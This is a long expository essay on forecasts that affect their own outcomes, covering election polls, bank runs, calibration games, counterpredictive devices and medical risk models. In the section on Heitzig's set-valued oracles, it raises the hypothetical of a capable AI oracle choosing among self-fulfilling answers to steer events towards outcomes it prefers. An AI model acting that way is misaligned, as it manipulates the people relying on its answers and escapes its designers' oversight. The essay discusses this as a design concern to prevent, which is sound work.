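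Experimenters can separate them by deciding which poll each person sees. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked to others about their vote. The effect may not appear in every setting. In an experiment with mock elections published in 1971, voters switched to the leader or the underdog only when the experimenters added material meant to arouse their emotions to the poll results.

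A forecast of a candidate's chance of winning may have more effect than a forecast of her vote share, because it makes a small lead look large. If a candidate's expected share is 52%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, her chance of winning is about 84%. In 2020 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and reduced turnout. If mainly the favourite's supporters stay at home, as in the earlier election model, a forecast can hurt the favourite even if nobody sympathises with the underdog.

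Sympathy seems to matter as well. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute bandwagon shifts to quick, unreflective judgement and underdog shifts to concern about fairness. Evidence from real elections does not settle which effect is usually stronger. In Britain between 1885 and 1910, constituencies voted on different days, so late voters could react to actual results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes the question as still in dispute and suggests the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters react to polls or to votes already cast.

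Simon's proof holds whether the response slopes up or down, because a continuous response has a fixed point either way. But the direction matters a good deal to a pollster who wants to find that point.

### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The correct forecast depends on that belief. In the wheat market, suppose farmers expect the average of the published price, *P*, and last year's $10. The harvest price is then 9.5 − 0.25*P*, and the correct forecast is $7.60. If the forecaster expects full belief and publishes $8, the harvest price will be $7.50.

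These demands are real, but the analyst only has to be right about the response to the report that is published. If an analyst misjudges the response function and publishes the report that would be correct under that mistaken version, the forecast's error equals the analyst's error about the response to that report. For example, suppose an analyst thinks that publishing a forecast of *p* makes the chance of a bank run 0.24 + 0.6*p*, when it is really 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The analyst publishes 0.6 and the true chance becomes 0.56, so the forecast is wrong by 0.04, the same as the error about the response. The analyst does not need to know what depositors would do on hearing 0.1 or 0.9.

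The forecaster in the theorem solves for the fixed point beforehand and publishes once. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to require a forecaster to publish a forecast, watch it fail, adjust it, and repeat until the forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, call this common misreading an "admittedly tempting mistake". It makes the task look even harder, because the adjustments need not converge. If a published forecast of *P* led to a wheat price of 20 − 1.5*P*, a forecaster who published $7 and kept correcting it would go to $9.50, then $5.75, then about $11.40, moving further each time from $8, which would have been correct if published at the start.

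People also learn from their own mistakes, which can help the forecaster. Palacio-Vera models a large group of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Everyone revises their expectations after each error. If hermits make up a significant share of the group, it settles at a stable outcome, and a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public one. This relaxes Grunberg and Modigliani's most demanding assumption, but only for situations that repeat often enough for people to learn.

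### Votes are not continuous

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, since an electorate consists of a whole number of people. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in a 1998 letter to a newspaper, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon published a reply to Aubert in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997).

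The critics are right that the theorem doesn't cover whole votes. An electorate of one contrary person, who always votes against the candidate the forecast favours, has no correct forecast. But in a large electorate a forecast can come very close. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine votes. With a forecast of 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and with a forecast of 10,000 it can't be above it. So there must be two forecasts, one vote apart, where the lower one produces a result at or above itself and the higher one produces a result at or below itself. Their results differ by at most nine votes and the forecasts by one, so the two errors add up to at most ten votes. One of the forecasts is therefore off by five votes or fewer, which is 0.05% of the electorate and much smaller than the typical error in a poll.

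The objection does have force if many people switch at the same figure, or if one official decides for everyone, as in the Covid example. Mathematics can't determine whether that happens in a particular case, because it depends on the people involved. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on his assumptions about society, which it calls "protosociological". This seems a fair description of the proof, which shows only what follows if responses are continuous. But it doesn't justify Morgenstern's claim that every widely accepted forecast must fail. Aubert also objected to using mathematics to establish what is possible in society, and he thought the proof redundant because experience had already shown that published election predictions can come true.

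A different problem can arise in markets, because a forecast may reveal information that traders didn't have. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later restated the original result with some caution, writing that at least one correct prediction exists in *most* cases of self-defeating prediction.

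### Several correct forecasts

The 1954 proofs guarantee at least one correct forecast, but there may be more. There is only one if changing the report by some amount always changes the event's probability by at most a fraction *L* of that amount, where *L* is less than 1. If *p* and *q* were both correct, the distance between *f*(*p*) and *f*(*q*) would equal the distance between *p* and *q*. But the condition limits it to at most *L* times that distance, so *p* and *q* must be the same number. This is part of a theorem by the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach.

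The theorem also implies that repeated re-forecasting converges, which is why the revisions in the first bank example approached 0.5. *L* is 0.6 in that example, so each revision leaves 60% of the previous error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A steeply falling response can't produce a second correct forecast, because a falling curve meets the rising diagonal only once. Several correct forecasts are possible only if *f* rises at least as fast as the diagonal over some range, meaning that people's reaction to a change in the forecast is at least as large as the change itself.

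In a two-candidate election, more than one forecast could be correct only if bandwagon effects were very strong. Suppose Alice's expected vote share rises linearly with her reported chance of winning, *p*, and is *k* percentage points higher when the forecast is certain victory than when it is certain defeat. If she expects 50% when the forecast is even, and her actual share follows a bell curve around its expected value with a standard deviation of two points, her chance of winning rises most steeply at *p* = 0.5, with a slope of about 0.2*k*. There can be more than one correct forecast only if this slope exceeds 1, which requires an effect larger than about five points. An effect of one point gives a slope of only 0.2, so just one forecast is correct. With an effect of eight points, forecasts of about 3%, 50% and 97% would all be correct.

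Bank runs are a more plausible case, since depositors have good reason to copy one another. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a certain bank. Its readers respond according to

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of any of these values is correct. If the newspaper starts between these values and repeatedly publishes the chance that its last forecast produced, its forecasts move away from 0.6 and towards 0.1 or 0.9. If it starts at 0.5, the next forecast is 0.476, followed by about 0.446, 0.410, 0.367 and 0.317, and the values keep falling towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the next values are about 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and they keep rising towards 0.9. If it starts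 at 0.61, the next value is 0.612, which is further from 0.6.

The slope of *f* at each fixed point explains this. It is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so a small error near either point shrinks with each revision. At 0.6 it is about 1.22, so a small error grows by about 22% each time. The outer two fixed points are therefore *stable* and the middle one is *unstable*. A forecaster who knows *f* exactly could still publish 0.6 and be right, but one who only publishes, observes and corrects will end up at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on whether the first forecast was below or above 0.6.

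When more than one forecast would be correct, the forecaster can affect what happens by choosing among them. If a thousand banks have this response function, about a hundred will suffer runs if the newspaper reports 0.1 for all of them, and about nine hundred will if it reports 0.9. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in either case. A forecaster who knows *f* has to choose between these reports, and the facts about the banks don't determine the choice. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy may also have reasons to prefer some correct forecasts to others.

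This power can be useful. In Palacio-Vera's model, if all or nearly all the members of a group are trackers, a correct public prediction may be possible when a correct private one isn't. An analyst who keeps quiet about the bank may have no good forecast, because she may be unable to tell what depositors will expect of one another. If she publishes a forecast of 0.1 and depositors fully believe it, it gives them a shared expectation and comes true. The main difficulty is then getting depositors to believe her. But if they would believe any forecast she published, she could also ruin the bank with an equally accurate forecast of 0.9.

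### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes letting a forecast influence events without letting the forecaster choose which correct forecast to give. He is mainly concerned with AI systems designed only to answer questions, known as *oracles*. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answer, so he doesn't object to the answer affecting events. He worries that a capable system could learn to pick whichever correct answer leads to an outcome it prefers. In his scheme, the system reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

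To make this work, Heitzig extends the response function to sets, so that *f*(*C*) is the probability of the event if the forecaster announces the set *C*. Announcing the number 0.3 is the special case where *C* contains only 0.3. Announcing the empty set amounts to refusing to answer, which he treats as the baseline.

*C* should at least contain *f*(*C*), but this requirement allows far too many sets. For the newspaper's bank, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it, so the forecaster would again have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but depositors would learn nothing from that forecast.

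Heitzig therefore asks for *strong self-consistency*. A set *C* has this property if

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a subset of *C*}.

Someone who hears *C* may narrow it to any part of it, *C*′, and act as though *C*′ had been the answer. They may act on the whole set, one number from it, or none of it. Strong self-consistency means that whichever part they act on, the resulting probability is in *C*, and that every probability in *C* can result from acting on some part of it.

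Let *F*(*C*) be the set of probabilities that can result from acting on parts of *C*. *C* is strongly self-consistent if *F*(*C*) = *C*. Enlarging *C* only adds parts for people to act on, so it never removes anything from *F*(*C*). A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski then guarantees that one strongly self-consistent set lies inside all the others. This set is the *least fixed point* of *F*, and Heitzig's forecaster always reports it. The theorem doesn't require continuity, so the forecaster has an answer even when no single number is correct, although that answer may then run from 0 to 1.

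The least fixed point can be an awkward collection of separate points, so Heitzig also gives a version in which every answer is an interval. The answer is the interval between the baseline and the fixed point that repeated re-forecasting reaches from the baseline, provided two conditions hold. The response to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the reported number rises, and announcing a range must never produce a probability outside the range of responses to the single numbers in it.

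For the bank with a baseline of 0.2 and the response 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the interval has to contain 0.2, because depositors might ignore the announcement. It also has to contain 0.32, because depositors might act on 0.2, and every later revision for the same reason. The revisions approach 0.5, so the smallest possible answer is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. If depositors act on any number in it, the probability is between 0.32 and 0.5, and if they ignore it, the probability is 0.2, so the probability stays in the interval either way.

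| Response to a single number | Baseline | Correct single reports | Heitzig's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 whatever the report | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 alone |
| 0.08 + 0.6*p* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 alone |
| 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The newspaper's bank | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| The newspaper's bank | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The third row shows a drawback of announcing an interval. This bank has only one correct report, 0.5, so the interval takes away no choice, but a depositor who hears "between 0.2 and 0.5" still learns less than one who hears "0.5". A run will have a definite probability after the announcement, but that probability depends on how people read the interval. It is 0.41 if they act on the midpoint, 0.35, and 0.5 if they act on the upper end. Someone who would move their savings if the risk reached 45% can't tell from the interval whether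 to do so.

In the last two rows, the answer omits some correct forecasts. With a baseline of 0.5, the interval contains 0.1 but not 0.6 or 0.9, while a baseline slightly above 0.6 would give an interval that extends up to 0.9. Heitzig considers the omission right because someone who starts at the baseline and keeps re-forecasting would never reach the other fixed points. But the baseline may only reflect what depositors happened to believe that week, and a small difference in it can determine whether the answer sounds reassuring or alarming.

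He also offers an even-handed version, which treats the possible outcomes alike by reporting the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every correct single report. For the newspaper's bank, this gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which would tell depositors very little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The system's designer has to choose, and so takes over some of the forecaster's discretion.

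His worked example shows what can happen when the second condition fails. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the correct single answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Wide ranges unsettle her and her investors, which pulls the outcome towards a baseline of 0.4. The least fixed point then consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It would be hard to explain to her why 0.31 is a possible answer and 0.35 isn't. The even-handed answer is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, and if it is announced, her chance of success is about 0.41.

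The proposal also requires more knowledge than the 1954 proofs did. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had to know how people respond to single numbers, and an error mattered only at the number published. Heitzig's forecaster has to predict the response to every set that might go into the calculation, and almost none of these sets will be announced. He lists this as an open problem, since only the report actually made can be checked against an outcome.

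## Forecasts that make themselves false

Imagine a box with a green light and a red light. When someone types in a prediction of which light will flash next, the box flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine a *counterpredictive device* and points out that it is easy to build. A short computer program would do, and it could be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

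The box seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of determinism. In 1814 the French mathematician imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and so could calculate the whole future. This intelligence should be able to work out which light will flash, but if it has to type its answer into the box, the answer will be wrong.

### Unpredictable from within

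The philosopher Michael Scriven raised the problem in 1965, in "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". In his version, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, the person being predicted has the same information, works out the same prediction, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour can be unpredictable even if determinism is true.

Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the other person could finish their calculations. Suppose each needs to take one more step than the other takes. Either could finish if the other had a fixed allowance of steps, but no pair of allowances lets both finish. So the predictor may fail only for lack of time, or may succeed because the other person runs out of time first.

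This reply doesn't help a predictor who has to type the prediction into the box. As Ismael notes, extra time and computing power make no difference in that case, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction.

In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished a predictor outside the universe from one inside it. Determinism implies that an outside predictor could in principle foresee everything, since its predictions don't affect what it predicts. But a prediction made inside the universe may help cause the event it predicts, so determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could predict everything.

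Ismael adds that determinism doesn't guarantee a predictor inside the universe the information it would need. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete, because an object missing from it could always have exerted a force. Someone inside the universe could collect facts forever without learning that the list was complete. The problem is easier to see in relativity, where what happens here in an hour can depend on anything now within a light-hour, including Jupiter. Nobody here can yet know what is happening on Jupiter now, because no signal has had time to arrive.

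This removes the apparent contradiction between determinism and the box, but the predictor gets the box wrong because its own answer is the input, not because it lacks information. A bystander who knows how the box works and sees what the predictor types can say which light will flash, without knowing anything about Jupiter. Ismael agrees that the box is easy to predict when somebody else supplies the input.

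### A correct forecast that nobody can announce

Suppose Gita types "green" while Hugo watches. Hugo writes "red" on a slip of paper, and the box flashes red. Gita could have written the same forecast on a slip, since she knew what she was going to type. Both know the correct forecast, but neither can type it into the box and still be right.

The same is true of the earlier examples in which no report was correct. If officials impose social distancing whenever the published chance of many cases is above one half, every published forecast is badly wrong. Yet anyone who has read the forecast can predict the number of cases perfectly, provided the officials don't react to this second prediction. When a response function has no fixed point, a forecaster may still know what will happen, but can't give a correct forecast to the people who will react to it.

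A box can work against its forecasts without creating this limit. Suppose a second box takes a probability *p* that it will flash green, and then flashes green with probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 50% is correct, although every other forecast makes itself false. The original box has no correct forecast because its response jumps from one light to the other.

Ismael observes that forecasters can ignore the effects of their forecasts when predicting tides or Oscar winners, but that these effects are very disruptive in social life, where anyone inclined to be disagreeable can act to make a prediction false.

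### No fixed rule is calibrated against everyone

Calibration is a property of long records, so perhaps a forecaster who faces a contrary person every week could be calibrated even though no single report is correct.

Every Saturday, the local newspaper publishes a probability *p* that Frieda will open her shop on Sunday. She opens exactly when *p* is below 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, she opens, and the forecast is off by 1 − *p*, which is more than 0.5. If *p* is 0.5 or more, she stays closed, and the forecast is off by *p*, which is at least 0.5.

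These errors can't cancel out over time, because Frieda does the same thing every time she sees the same number. For any given report, the share of Sundays on which she opens is therefore 0 or 1, and it differs from the report by at least 0.5. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) uses this kind of opponent to show that nobody can guarantee calibration when the other side sees the forecast before acting.

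Keeping the forecast in a sealed envelope until Monday wouldn't help if the newspaper chooses it by a deterministic rule, because Frieda could work out the number herself by applying the rule to the past record. Suppose the newspaper starts at 50% and afterwards reports the share of past Sundays on which she opened. She stays closed on the first Sunday, so the next report is 0% and she opens. The share is now one half, so the newspaper reports 50% and she stays closed again. From then on, the newspaper reports 50% in odd-numbered weeks and she stays closed. In even-numbered weeks it reports less than 50%, such as 33%, 40% or 43%, and she opens.

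Foster and Hart credit this impossibility result to papers that the statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes published in 1985. It was surprising partly because of a theorem Dawid had proved in 1982. If forecasters obey the laws of probability and always report their probability given the outcomes so far, they must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes showed that every such forecaster would be miscalibrated on some sequences of outcomes. The two results are consistent because the forecaster gives those sequences a probability of zero. But a forecaster's confidence in being calibrated is not evidence against facing someone like Frieda.

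### Choosing the number at random

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that a forecaster can avoid this impossibility by randomizing. It treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can defeat any method that doesn't randomize, but a randomized method can bring the forecasts as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

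*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simpler procedure than the original for events that either happen or don't. The newspaper reports only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and keeps a separate record of how often Frieda opened when it gave each report. If a report matches its record exactly, the newspaper uses it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so two neighbouring reports must exist where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The newspaper picks one of these two at random.

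Suppose the newspaper has published a forecast of 40% fifty times, and Frieda opened on 23 of those occasions (46%). It has also published 50% fifty times, and she opened on 24 of those (48%). The 40% forecast has therefore been six points too low and the 50% forecast two points too high. The newspaper chooses between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their errors, so it publishes 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4.

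If Frieda now opens, the 40% record gets worse, because she has already opened too often after that report, but the 50% record improves. If she stays closed, the opposite happens. We can compare these effects by multiplying the chosen report's past error by its new error. The product is positive if the new error adds to the past one and negative if it offsets it.

| | Newspaper draws 40% (chance 1/4) | Newspaper draws 50% (chance 3/4) | Average |
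|---|---|---|---|
| Frieda opens | 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036 | −0.02 × 0.5 = −0.010 | 0.0015 |
| Frieda stays closed | 0.06 × −0.4 = −0.024 | −0.02 × −0.5 = 0.010 | 0.0015 |

The average is the same in both rows, so Frieda can't damage the records by choosing one action over the other. The average is slightly above zero only because of the gap between 40% and 50%, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Luck still moves the records, but its effect on the averages fades over the weeks. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error ends up no larger than half a step of the grid, which is five percentage points here and would be half a point with 101 possible reports.

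### What the other side may know

The procedure works even if Frieda knows exactly how it operates, has the complete record, and calculates each Saturday that the chances are 1/4 and 3/4, as long as she can't react to the number the newspaper draws. If she sees it, she can open after 40% and stay closed after 50%, which picks out the two positive products in the table. Their average is 0.0165, eleven times as large as before, and the errors build up.

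Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, impose the same condition through the order of events. The opponent sets the outcome probabilities before the forecaster draws a report. The opponent may use everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the current round's random draw.

The forecaster therefore achieves calibration by making the outcome insensitive to which number is actually published. Once the chances of publishing 40% and 50% are fixed, replacing one number with the other would make no difference to whether Frieda opens. The claim that calibration excludes influence is therefore true in another form, because a forecaster who wants a guarantee of exact calibration against every possible opponent has to prevent the published number from affecting the event. But the newspaper will still be calibrated if Frieda responds to the chances themselves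 or to last week's number.

The condition is easy to satisfy for rain, but hard for bank runs. A forecast that depositors see only after they have decided whether to withdraw their money can't cause a run, but it also can't help them decide. It could still help people whose actions don't affect the run, such as someone choosing whether to accept the bank's cheques the next day.

Another option is to relax the standard of calibration. Suppose a forecaster reports a 30.01% chance of rain on two hundred days, and it rains on ten of them. On another hundred days the forecaster reports 29.99%, and it rains on eighty. Taken separately, both reports are badly wrong, but it rained on ninety of the three hundred days, or exactly 30%. Foster and Hart call a forecaster *smoothly calibrated* if the errors are small after averaging over nearby reports in this way. They prove that a deterministic rule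 can guarantee smooth calibration even when the other side sees every forecast before acting.

Smooth calibration can also be used to find correct forecasts. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a vote share or a price, and depends on the forecast in the same continuous way each time, smooth calibration keeps most forecasts close to fixed points, even if the forecaster doesn't know the response function. When the price of wheat was 20 − 1.5*P*, a forecaster who kept publishing the last observed price moved further and further from $8. A smoothly calibrated forecaster would mostly publish prices near $8, provided prices stayed within fixed limits.

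Smooth calibration against Frieda, though, means alternating between numbers just below and just above 50%. Foster and Hart argue that the weaker standard does decision-makers little harm, because people whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast treat 49.99% and 50.01% almost alike. That seems right for most readers of the newspaper, although the last digit reveals the outcome, as it did with the Covid forecaster who tossed a coin.

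### When the outcome depends on the number drawn

Perdomo considers the case that Foster and Vohra exclude. The forecaster sees the facts about a person, *x*, and draws a prediction, *p*, possibly at random. The outcome can depend on both *x* and the number drawn in any way, including sudden jumps.

The prediction must not change the facts it was based on. A prediction of heart disease may change a patient's treatment and habits, and so the chance of disease, but it can't change how much the patient smoked in the past. The way outcomes respond to facts and predictions must also stay the same from one case to the next. Frieda's rule meets this condition, but a person who studied the forecaster and kept changing tactics would not.

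In return for allowing the outcome to respond to the drawn number, Perdomo asks the forecaster to pass only a set of tests chosen in advance. In his main worked-out guarantee, there are *k* tests, each with values between −1 and 1 that vary continuously with the prediction. After learning from *n* cases, the forecaster's average error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at most

√(*k*/*n*) + 4√((ln *k* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*).

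With a hundred tests and a 1% risk of failure, this upper limit is about 0.22 after ten thousand cases and 0.022 after a million. It covers the worst response function, so a forecaster would often do better. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to *n*²*k*, and Perdomo stresses that finding such predictions is in many cases about as easy as ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect the data. The 1954 papers had shown only that correct forecasts exist, not how someone who doesn't know the response function could find suitable ones.

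Perdomo's other main result is that, for yes-or-no outcomes scored by squared error, a predictor that passes the right tests is *performatively stable*. This means that none of a given set of rival predictors would have scored better on the data that the predictor itself produced. Earlier proofs that learning methods reach stable predictors had assumed that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions.

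Stability is a weak reason to favor a forecaster. In Perdomo's earlier example, where the event's probability is always 0.01 away from the report, the calibrated forecaster stays at or just above 0.5, the event happens about half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25. Reporting 0 every time would have made the event rare and cut the error to 0.01. Someone who checks alternatives against the recorded outcomes will miss this, because a report of 0 has an error of 0.5 on those outcomes, and will conclude that the forecaster was right not to use it.

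The calibrated forecasts in this example are almost as inaccurate as possible, because no rule that bases a definite report on the facts would score noticeably worse than 0.25. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must not only match outcomes but also use its power to steer them. This follows if accuracy is the only goal, but steering towards accuracy can be harmful. In his example, reports of 0 and 1 have the same squared error, 0.01. If the event is a student dropping out of school, a report of 0 keeps nearly every student in school, while a report of 1 makes nearly every student leave.

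### What calibration is worth without knowledge

The newspaper's procedure uses only its own past errors, so it would give calibrated forecasts of rain without weather data and of elections without polls. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the procedure corrects the past record and doesn't really predict anything. They think the procedure makes the good calibration of well-known forecasters less mysterious. The polling website FiveThirtyEight, for example, had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events by June 2019, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart argue that calibration is too easy to achieve to be surprising, but they don't claim that such forecasters consciously balance their errors.

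If people without knowledge can be calibrated, calibration can't be a test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score instead, because it splits into two parts. The first measures calibration, as the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was given. The second, the *refinement score*, is the average variance of the outcomes that followed the same forecast. It is low when the forecaster has sorted the occasions into groups with similar outcomes, which takes knowledge.

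Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always reports 50% is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from poor refinement. A forecaster who reports 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, all of it from poor calibration. The second forecaster has noticed the pattern but reports the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the share of earlier days with that forecast on which it rained lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the whole calibration part. Here the 75% soon becomes 100% and the 25% becomes 0%. No such correction helps the forecaster who always reports 50%, because that forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

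Their comparison scores both sets of forecasts against the outcomes that actually occurred. This is harmless for rain, which forecasts don't affect, but a bank that would have survived a published 75% forecast of failure might not survive a 100% forecast. When forecasts affect outcomes, the corrected forecasts are sure to beat the originals on the outcomes that follow the correction, but they might be less accurate than the originals would have been if they had been published instead.

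Calibration does have value in itself for people who use forecasts but don't make them. A traveller who knows that every city's rain forecasts are calibrated can carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%, without first studying how the local forecasters use their numbers. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than was forecast. When the company switched to a far more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

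Suppose someone treats each calibrated forecast as correct and takes the best action given that forecast. Over a long period, they would have gained almost nothing from any consistent change, such as leaving the umbrella at home every time they took it. Economists call this *no swap regret*. According to Roth and Shi, full calibration is a slow way to achieve it. With the best methods known when they wrote, halving the average calibration error took about eight times as many rounds. They show that forecasts of a single quantity can meet a weaker condition that still guarantees every user low swap regret, and halving the regret then takes only about four times as many rounds.

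This guarantee also assumes that the outcomes are fixed. That is reasonable for one small depositor, because withdrawing a few thousand dollars won't decide whether the bank survives, but it isn't reasonable for all the depositors together. If the newspaper's forecast of 0.9 causes runs at 900 of 1,000 banks, no depositor who withdrew money has reason to regret it, although nearly all of them would have been better off if the newspaper had published 0.1.

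In a repeated game, each player's forecasts can affect how the other behaves. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, consider two players who each make calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and choose the best response to those forecasts. In the long run, their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which neither player could gain by consistently replacing one action with another.

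Morgenstern's example of Holmes and Moriarty illustrates this. Suppose that every day each man chooses one of two railway stations, and Moriarty wins if they choose the same one. The only correlated equilibrium is for each of the four combinations to occur a quarter of the time. If Moriarty's calibrated forecasts often gave a 70% chance that Holmes would choose a particular station, Moriarty would go there and win on 70% of those days, and Holmes would have reason to change his behaviour. So in the long run nearly all of their forecasts must be close to 50%. Both men can end up with accurate probabilities, although these don't help them choose a station. Morgenstern, by contrast, thought that their guesses about each other would never settle.

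## Forecasts used to decide what to do

Doctors who treat high-risk patients can make forecasts false as reliably as Frieda does. Suppose diabetic patients have a 30% risk of a serious infection after a certain operation, and a preventive drug cuts the risk to 10%. Doctors give the drug to any patient whose forecast risk is above 20%.

Before the hospital had a forecasting model, none of these patients received the drug and 30% got infections, so a model that forecasts 30% matches the old records. Once doctors use the model, they treat all of these patients, and only 10% get infections. The forecast is now 20 percentage points too high because it led doctors to give the drug, which prevents 200 infections in every 1,000 patients. If the hospital responds by lowering the forecast to 10%, doctors stop giving the drug, the risk returns to 30%, and the forecast is 20 points too low.

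The response function *f*(*p*) is 0.3 for reports up to 0.2 and 0.1 for reports above 0.2, so no report matches the infection rate it leads to. A statistician who refitted the model to each year's results would report 30% one year and 10% the next, and patients would get the drug every other year. Both reports are off by 20 percentage points, but reporting 30% leads to 100 infections per 1,000 patients, while reporting 10% leads to 300.

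### Models that stay calibrated

Hospitals often adopt a forecasting model because it was accurate in a validation study. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that accuracy is evidence that the model helps patients.

In this simplified setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether they have diabetes, and the outcome either happens or doesn't. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which means one type of patient and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

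Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, if the model was calibrated on the old data, it stays calibrated in use exactly when, for each type of patient, either the treatment hasn't changed or it has no effect on the outcome. For each type, the change in risk equals the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect. The two types have different forecasts, and each forecast matched the old risk, so it can match the new risk only if that product is zero. For the diabetic patients, treatment goes from 0 to 1 and its effect is −20 points, so the forecast is 20 points too high. This is the earlier argument about sealed and announced forecasts, applied to each type of patient.

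Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. This seems slightly too strong. If a model that predicts infections leads doctors to stop giving a drug to patients who don't benefit from it, the infection rate doesn't change and the model stays calibrated, but the patients avoid the side effects and the hospital saves money.

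Part of the result holds for any number of patient types. The expected number of infections under a calibrated model is the sum of its forecasts. Similar patients get the same forecasts before and after, so if the model is calibrated both times, the expected number of infections hasn't changed. But individual risks may have changed a great deal, because increases and decreases can cancel out among patients with the same forecast, as they did among the thousand banks. This can't happen in the setting with one yes-or-no feature, because each type has its own forecast.

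### A harmful model that looks accurate

Medical researchers check calibration much less often than *discrimination*, which is how well a model separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

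Suppose half the hospital's patients have diabetes, and the others have a 10% risk without the drug. The model's AUC on the old data is about 0.66. After doctors start treating the diabetic patients, both groups have a 10% risk, and the AUC falls to 0.5. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might drop the model when its forecasts were helping to prevent the most infections.

The opposite can also happen. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre decides to reserve the therapy for patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But in this example only fast-growing tumours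 respond to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the only patients it helped.

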